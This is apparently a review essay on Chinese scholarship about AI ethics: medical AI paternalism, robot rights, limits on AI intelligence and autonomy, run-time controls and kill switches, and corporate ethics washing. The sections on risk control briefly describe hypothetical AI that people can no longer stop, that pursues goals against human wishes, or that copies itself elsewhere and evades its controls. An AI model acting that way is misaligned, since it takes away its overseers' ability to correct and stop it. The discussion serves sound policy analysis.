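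Their most striking evidence concerns a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed. In a study of more than 27,000 patients, the system missed 67% of sepsis cases. This serious failure shows that the system was inaccurate, not that it was paternalistic. The distinction matters because medical AI is improving. A very accurate system would weaken the objection about reliability but worsen the loss of autonomy, since doctors and patients would have less reason to question it.

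Lv and Du say hospitals should obtain explicit consent before using a decision aid, let patients see the data on their devices and allow them to opt out. Designers should study patients' values early on, make the system explain its recommendations, let patients overrule it and keep correcting its biases after release. One tool they discuss lets patients work through imaginary medical situations, so that the software learns from their own values rather than from other people's data. Designers have these duties before any harm occurs, which makes the duties more useful than a rule about whom to blame afterwards.

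Lv and Du argue that doctors should learn enough about AI to check and explain its advice, and should keep limited authority over the final decision. Their example is another sepsis warning system, which does not interrupt staff with pop-ups or phone calls and lets them decide whether and how to respond. They want doctor, patient and AI to work together in a "medical democracy" with only limited paternalism.

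Keeping the doctor in charge gives patients someone who can answer for a decision. But Lv and Du also say that medical staff may be unable to understand or explain why a system gives a particular diagnosis. The doctor could then be blamed for a machine that nobody in the hospital can check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Du's 2017 division of responsibility offers the doctor some protection, because it makes the manufacturer and the hospital answerable too.

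The Taiwanese philosopher Ho Tsung-hsing gives a different reason for restricting machine paternalism. In *反思機器人的道德擬人主義*, Ho (2020) rejects the idea that robots are subject to the same moral rules as people. People can accept some interference from a friend or a doctor because they have a relationship with that person and can resent or forgive what the person does. Ho argues that a robot should face stricter limits than a human because it lacks personhood and cannot take part in such a relationship. This argument would apply even to a perfectly reliable robot.

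### Whether robots have rights

A robot that is responsible for nothing might still have claims on people, as a newborn baby does, so the 2017 position on responsibility does not settle whether robots have rights. Du is credited with an article on robot rights, 论机器人权利, from about 2015, but what it argues is unconfirmed.

In *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* (2020), Yang Tongjin, an environmental philosopher at Guangxi University, makes a full case for widening moral concern to robots. Yang distinguishes moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it, from moral patients, to whom agents owe consideration. Environmental philosophers used this distinction to argue for duties to animals, plants and ecosystems. Yang extends it to advanced social robots that closely resemble adult humans, such as Ava in the film *Ex Machina*.

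Yang gives four arguments. People who abuse robots may get into the habit of abusing people, as Immanuel Kant feared about cruelty to animals. Abusing a robot also damages the abuser's own character. If a robot behaves much as a person does, people should treat it much as they treat a person, since they know other people's minds only through behaviour too. A society in which people use sex robots without consent would come to accept a culture of rape. Only the third argument, from behaviour, is for the robot's own sake. The others are mainly about protecting people, and a society could act on them by banning certain products or kinds of abuse without giving robots rights.

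Yang names the ethicist Gan Shaoping among the opponents. They think a robot that follows moral principles is only running its program and does not understand them. Feng similarly argues that a legal person must be able to understand rights and duties, and that the law must also have good reason to grant it that status. A company qualifies because humans act for it and benefit from it. A chimpanzee beaten for stealing a banana learns that it cannot take bananas, but not that it ought not to, and Feng thinks robots are in the same position. This argument is less persuasive than it was in 2019, because language models can now discuss at length what people ought to do and why. Feng would have to show that they do so without understanding.

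Feng's practical argument, that legal personhood for robots could protect manufacturers, has held up better. It would be like a pet owner setting aside a small sum as the pet's "own" property, then telling a passer-by whom the pet has bitten that no more money is available. This supports Du by showing how a robot's supposed responsibility could become an excuse for the people behind it. Feng adds that the law can protect animals, and even ordinary property, without giving them rights.

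Other Chinese legal scholars leave more room for change. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, sees no legal obstacle to making AI a person in civil law. In Shi's view, money from compulsory insurance could serve the same purpose as a company's registered capital. But Shi does not think the change is urgent while existing law can cope, and would decide the matter by what serves human interests. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, expects robots to remain tools at first and perhaps to gain a fictional legal personality later, possibly starting with copyright. Jia Jian (2021), in *被害者視角*, asks how criminal law might protect AI entities as victims. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng does not want to wait for the law, and told 新民周刊 that people should stop seeing humanoid robots purely as tools and regard them as "potential others".

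Sun Weiping's *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots* (2024) comes closest to challenging Du directly. Sun expects that robots may claim rights that people once reserved for themselves, and argues that they should then take on matching responsibilities. Du could accept that a robot deserves some protection without accepting that it has responsibilities, since babies and animals are protected but have none. A robot that really understood its duties and could make amends would be a harder case. Du claims that autonomy and learning are not enough, which leaves open what would be enough.

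Classical Chinese thought plays only a small part in this debate. Yang Tongjin writes that people who take on duties to nature and to robots will become "citizens of heaven" (天民), an expression from the *Mencius*. But Yang adds this after making the case for robots, mostly with arguments from Kant and from Western environmental and robot ethics. Feng, on the other side, relies heavily on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen.

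## Controlling AI risk through limits and governance

Du's 2016 article on AI safety, 人工智能安全问题及其解决进路, addresses the danger of a system that people can no longer stop. Good moral judgement may reduce the harm a robot does, and a division of responsibility settles who must answer for the remaining harm, but neither helps much with a system like this.

Secondary accounts of the article divide its remedies into internal and external measures. The internal measures apply to the AI system itself and consist of ethical design and limits on where it is used, how autonomous it is and how intelligent it becomes. The external measures are scientists' responsibility for what they build, international cooperation, public acceptance of the technology and safety assessment. These accounts report which remedies Du favoured but not how Du argued for each.

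A hospital that buys a robot to deliver drugs could apply much of this list. It could keep the robot out of intensive care, let it choose its route but not the doses, and buy software no more capable than the job requires. An outside laboratory could test the robot before it is put to use.

### Superintelligence and the ceiling on intelligence

The ceiling on intelligence makes most sense as a defence against superintelligence, a subject that became widely discussed after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and which turns the Earth and everything else within reach into paper clips. Xia thinks this machine is not intelligent enough, because anyone who really understood the order would know that it did not extend to the resources people need to live. For Bostrom, the machine may understand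 what people meant and make the paper clips anyway, since intelligence alone does not make it care about their wishes. A ceiling on intelligence could therefore make such accidents more likely if Xia is right, but would make them less dangerous if Bostrom is right.

Bostrom sorts the defences into motivation selection, which gives the machine acceptable goals, and capability control, which restricts what it can do. Du's ethical design is a form of motivation selection, and the various limits are forms of capability control. Bostrom calls a deliberate limit on intelligence "stunting". He warns that a machine limited too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one limited too much is just another piece of weak software. Du's own assessment of Bostrom is unconfirmed, but a ceiling on intelligence is worth proposing only if superintelligence is possible and ethical design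 might fail to make it safe.

Some other Chinese researchers have proposed safety measures that do not cap a machine's intelligence. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces the danger to opaque models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people cannot control. According to its abstract, the paper proposes assessing a system's capability, motivation and behaviour, making its workings interpretable, and strictly limiting its underlying values.

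### Whether the limits could work in 2026

A ceiling on intelligence requires a way to measure it, and there is no single scale. The same system may do advanced mathematics and fail at a household chore. Lawmakers have used computing power as a substitute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which triggers extra duties but not a ban. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. A ceiling would also have to apply in every country able to exceed it, because a government that imposed one alone would expect its rivals to carry on. The ceiling, which Du classes as an internal measure, therefore depends on international cooperation, one of the external measures.

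The idea has more support than it had in 2016. An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview prompted by the letter, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discusses why safety should be the top priority. The letter's proposal would in effect give the public a veto. "Public acceptance" in Du's list could also mean a veto, or it could mean persuading people to accept what companies have already decided to build.

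Autonomy is harder to limit now because developers sell it. An AI agent that writes software or handles a firm's paperwork is valuable largely because nobody has to approve each step. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "scientist AI" that would be intelligent but not autonomous, explaining and predicting things without having goals of its own. Yang Qingfeng notes in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025) that people often consider this proposal too idealistic. One reason for doubt is that a customer could turn such a system into an agent by connecting it to a simple program that carries out whatever the system predicts will work.

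Limits on use are the most practical item on Du's list, because a regulator can check whether a court or a hospital is using a product. But they would have to be exceptions to government policy, since the State Council issued opinions in August 2025 on an "AI+" campaign to spread AI throughout Chinese society. Safety assessment is getting harder. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, warns in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that AI systems are harder to test than older software and that traditional management methods are poorly suited to them.

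### Controls while the system is running

Wang Yanyu (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubts that the usual methods can contain AI's future risks. The abstract of *人工智能风险研究* argues that ethical constraints fail, companies fail to govern themselves, terrorists can use the technology, and innovation has no forbidden zones. The point about terrorists is especially damaging to ethical design, since anyone who wants a dangerous machine will leave the ethics out. The complaint about forbidden zones supports Du, because a ceiling on intelligence would create one. Wang proposes making AI risk a specialised field of research, which could inform controls but wouldn't impose any.

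*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026) is more concrete. It sorts safety problems into three levels according to what a checking procedure can establish:

- **R1:** engineers can prove in advance that the system is safe, because some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no.
- **R2:** they can only discover afterwards that it is unsafe. A search will eventually find a fault if there is one, but may run for ever if there is none.
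- **R3:** they cannot even be sure of discovering that it is unsafe.

Engineers might prove, for instance, that a payment program never sends more than 1,000 yuan without a password. They could hardly prove that an agent with internet access will never help a fraudster, though a single incident would show that it can. According to the abstract, AI's risks have not yet reached R3, but governance urgently needs to shift from proving safety beforehand to controlling systems as they run. The recommended controls are gates that hold back an action until it passes a check, rollback to an earlier state, isolation, human approval and graded permissions. The central proposal is a "civilisation-level" kill switch, supported by both built-in technology and outside institutions.

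The logic behind this is weaker than it looks, because engineers can prove things about a particular program even if no procedure can check every possible one. But the practical advice doesn't depend on it, since nobody can write down everything that "safe" means for a general-purpose system.

Run-time controls would serve Du's purpose better than a ceiling on intelligence. A bank could let an agent read accounts but not move money, then extend its permissions as it proved reliable. This would limit the agent's autonomy by degrees without anyone having to measure its intelligence. The kill switch is less reassuring because it works only if people notice the problem in time and the system hasn't already copied itself elsewhere. Whoever holds the switch must also be willing to lose money by using it, which is doubtful if that is the company selling the system.

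### Safety as a part of ethics

In the 2016 article, Du treats ethical design as one of several ways to make AI safe. By 2022 Du had made ethics the wider category. In the abstract of that year's article, Du places ethical design within a programme for preventing ethical risks and calls for flexible and effective measures. The distinction between safety and ethics is loose in Chinese, since 安全 means both safety and security, and people use it for anything from a crash to a leak of personal data.

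Official ethics review also treats safety as part of ethics. According to 新民晚报, under the AI measures reviewers are to focus on fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and the qualifications of staff. Reviewers therefore have to consider harms that a narrow safety test would miss. For example, a hospital may be able to switch off its triage software at any moment, but the software may still put poor patients at the back of the queue. However, a committee skilled in questions of consent and fairness may not know whether an agent could evade its controls.

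### From principles to action

Liu Lu and colleagues (2021) observe in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* that industry puts "technology first" and often overlooks ethical risk, citing Wu Hong and Du's 2021 article on turning principles into action. Yang and Du later count Wu and Du's article among the works that at least partly defend principles against critics who think them useless.

For example, a principle such as "protect privacy" can't change a product until someone decides which data the product may collect, who will check, and what happens if it fails the check. Brent Mittelstadt, whom Yang and Du also cite, argued in 2019 that medicine can rely on principles because doctors share an aim, have long-established professional norms and can lose their licence, while AI developers have little of this.

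In January 2025, Du's group of articles in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature emphasized ethical governance rather than binding law. Ethical governance steers technology through principles, review and education. The unsigned editor's note divides research on governing AI into ethical and legal approaches and predicts that the ethical approach will remain important for a long time because it is more flexible and agile. The note does not explain why it is more flexible, but a common argument is that a legislature may need years to pass a statute, while an ethics committee can revise its checklist within weeks of a new product's release.

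The second article in the same group describes a drawback of this flexibility. Yang and Du argue that AI ethics washing is harder to catch than greenwashing because it is more flexible, and they use the same word, 灵活性, that the note uses to praise ethical governance. A company can use this flexibility to improve its rules quickly, or to adapt them just as quickly to whatever it was already doing.

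### How ethics washing works

In Yang and Du's account of ethics washing, a company's product raises an ethical problem, P. The company takes an action, A, that does not solve P, then uses misleading information to present A as Aa, which looks like a solution. Neither A nor Aa is what the company should have done about P.

One of their cases is a video site, which their source identifies as YouTube. Its executives expressed support for climate policy while its algorithm recommended large amounts of climate misinformation. P is the misinformation, and A is the executives' statement, which did not change the recommendations. The statement becomes Aa when the company presents it as proof that it takes its responsibility seriously. A real solution would have changed the algorithm and let outsiders measure the effect.

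For Yang and Du, ethics washing involves a hypocritical motive and a false result. Regulators would do better to test for the result, which is much easier to establish than the motive. A useless ethics committee misleads the public just as badly if the manager sincerely believes it works. The definition also fits some of their examples poorly. They call corporate lobbying one of the most common forms of ethics washing and mention that Google, Amazon and Facebook gave money to nearly half of the US Senate in 2018. Such donations may lead to weaker laws, but they do not make anything look ethical.

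Yang and Du distinguish AI ethics washing from greenwashing in three ways. The first is the flexibility already mentioned, which comes from what Floridi calls "digital ethics shopping". Everyone accepts that protecting the environment is good, but AI has many competing sets of principles, and a company can pick or alter one to justify what it already does. Yang and Du concede that the principles may be converging but say they are still not unified.

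Yang and Du also think AI ethics washing is more of a performance. Companies set up ethics committees, but outsiders seldom learn how the committees operate or what they achieve. Their best example is the guidelines for trustworthy AI drafted by a group of experts advising the European Commission. The draft included "red lines" against lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people cannot understand and control. The last of these is close to Du's own wish to limit autonomy. DigitalEurope, a lobby whose members included Google, Apple and Microsoft, pushed to remove the red lines, and the final guidelines of 2019 left them out. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the result ethics washing. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, unlike the guidelines, has since banned social scoring, although it exempts military systems.

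The third difference is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so false claims about it can affect privacy, dignity and fairness almost anywhere. Yang and Du say that greenwashing, by contrast, mainly concerns the environment of a particular region. This is their weakest point, because a false claim about carbon emissions concerns the whole planet.

### Why companies do it and why it succeeds

Yang and Du describe four kinds of participant. Producers, both managers and employees, need their products to be seen as ethical but also have to control costs. "Ethics producers" are the institutions, scholars and company experts who supply the principles as part of their job, but they also want money and reputation. Consumers want their safety and privacy protected. Public managers want social order, though some may use their position for private gain.

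Producers choose safeguards partly on price, so if nobody can show that a real one works, a convincing imitation looks like better value. Yang and Du cite members of a disbanded Microsoft ethics team, who said competition had made the company's leaders impatient with long-term ethical questions. They also cite Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper as evidence that employees who resist tend to lose.

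More unusually, Yang and Du hold that consumers and public managers help cause ethics washing. Both groups fear AI and doubt that ethical principles work, so they demand strong assurances, which producers supply through ethics washing. It succeeds because producers know far more than anyone else about how their products work, and because checking their claims is beyond most individuals and expensive even for a government. Someone who believes a false promise of privacy may upload data they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and end up worse off than if the company had promised nothing.

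All the companies and institutions in these cases are American or European. The analysis should apply equally to Chinese firms, but Yang and Du do not test it on any.

### Whether the remedies escape the conflict of interest

Yang and Du's "outer" remedies are meant to narrow the two gaps. For the gap between producers and consumers, they recommend public education about technology ethics, easier access to information, and official channels where people can complain and get help with evidence. They also want producers to disclose how they design and test their products, as far as trade secrets allow. In their view, regulators should learn more about ethics, carry out proper reviews, and work with producers on detailed legal rules for testing products and tracing faults, with third parties involved to balance the interests of the two sides.

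The "inner" remedies deal with people's moral feelings. Before any scandal, schools and the media should encourage realistic expectations of AI ethics, and developers should involve everyone affected in assessing a product. After a scandal, victims should get psychological help, and the authorities should rebuild the public's moral confidence. This last step is risky because, if the authorities restore confidence before the company has fixed the fault, they will produce another Aa.

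Many of the outer remedies also rely on the parties whose interests caused the trouble. The producer decides, at least at first, what counts as a trade secret. Joint work on legal details gives companies another chance to do what DigitalEurope did in Brussels. China's AI ethics measures have a similar weakness because they rely on organisations to supervise themselves. A company's ethics committee acts against its employer's interests when it blocks a profitable product. But the measures also require logs that make faults traceable to a particular stage and the people responsible. An outside investigator could use these logs without relying on the committee's good will.

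The remedies most likely to work are therefore those that give power to someone who does not profit from the product, such as an independent tester or an official who handles complaints. Yang and Du recommend such remedies but say little about who would pay the testers or what penalty a company would face. Two proposals they review are firmer. Karen Yeung and colleagues want independent oversight with investigations and sanctions, and Ben Wagner wants external supervision and a clear account of how ethical rules relate to existing law. Yang and Du say the conflict between profit and the public interest is structural, so people can restrict it but not remove it, and they do not expect to solve ethics washing permanently.

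Yang and Du end by calling for researchers to play a larger role in AI ethics. Only four of the 52 experts who drew up the European guidelines were ethicists, and Yang and Du conclude that the ethicists had little say. A larger group of ethicists might have defended the red lines, as Metzinger did. But Yang and Du also count scholars among the ethics producers, who want reputation and whose research may come to favour the companies that fund it. If they had depended on company grants, even forty ethicists might have been easier to persuade than four with secure university posts.
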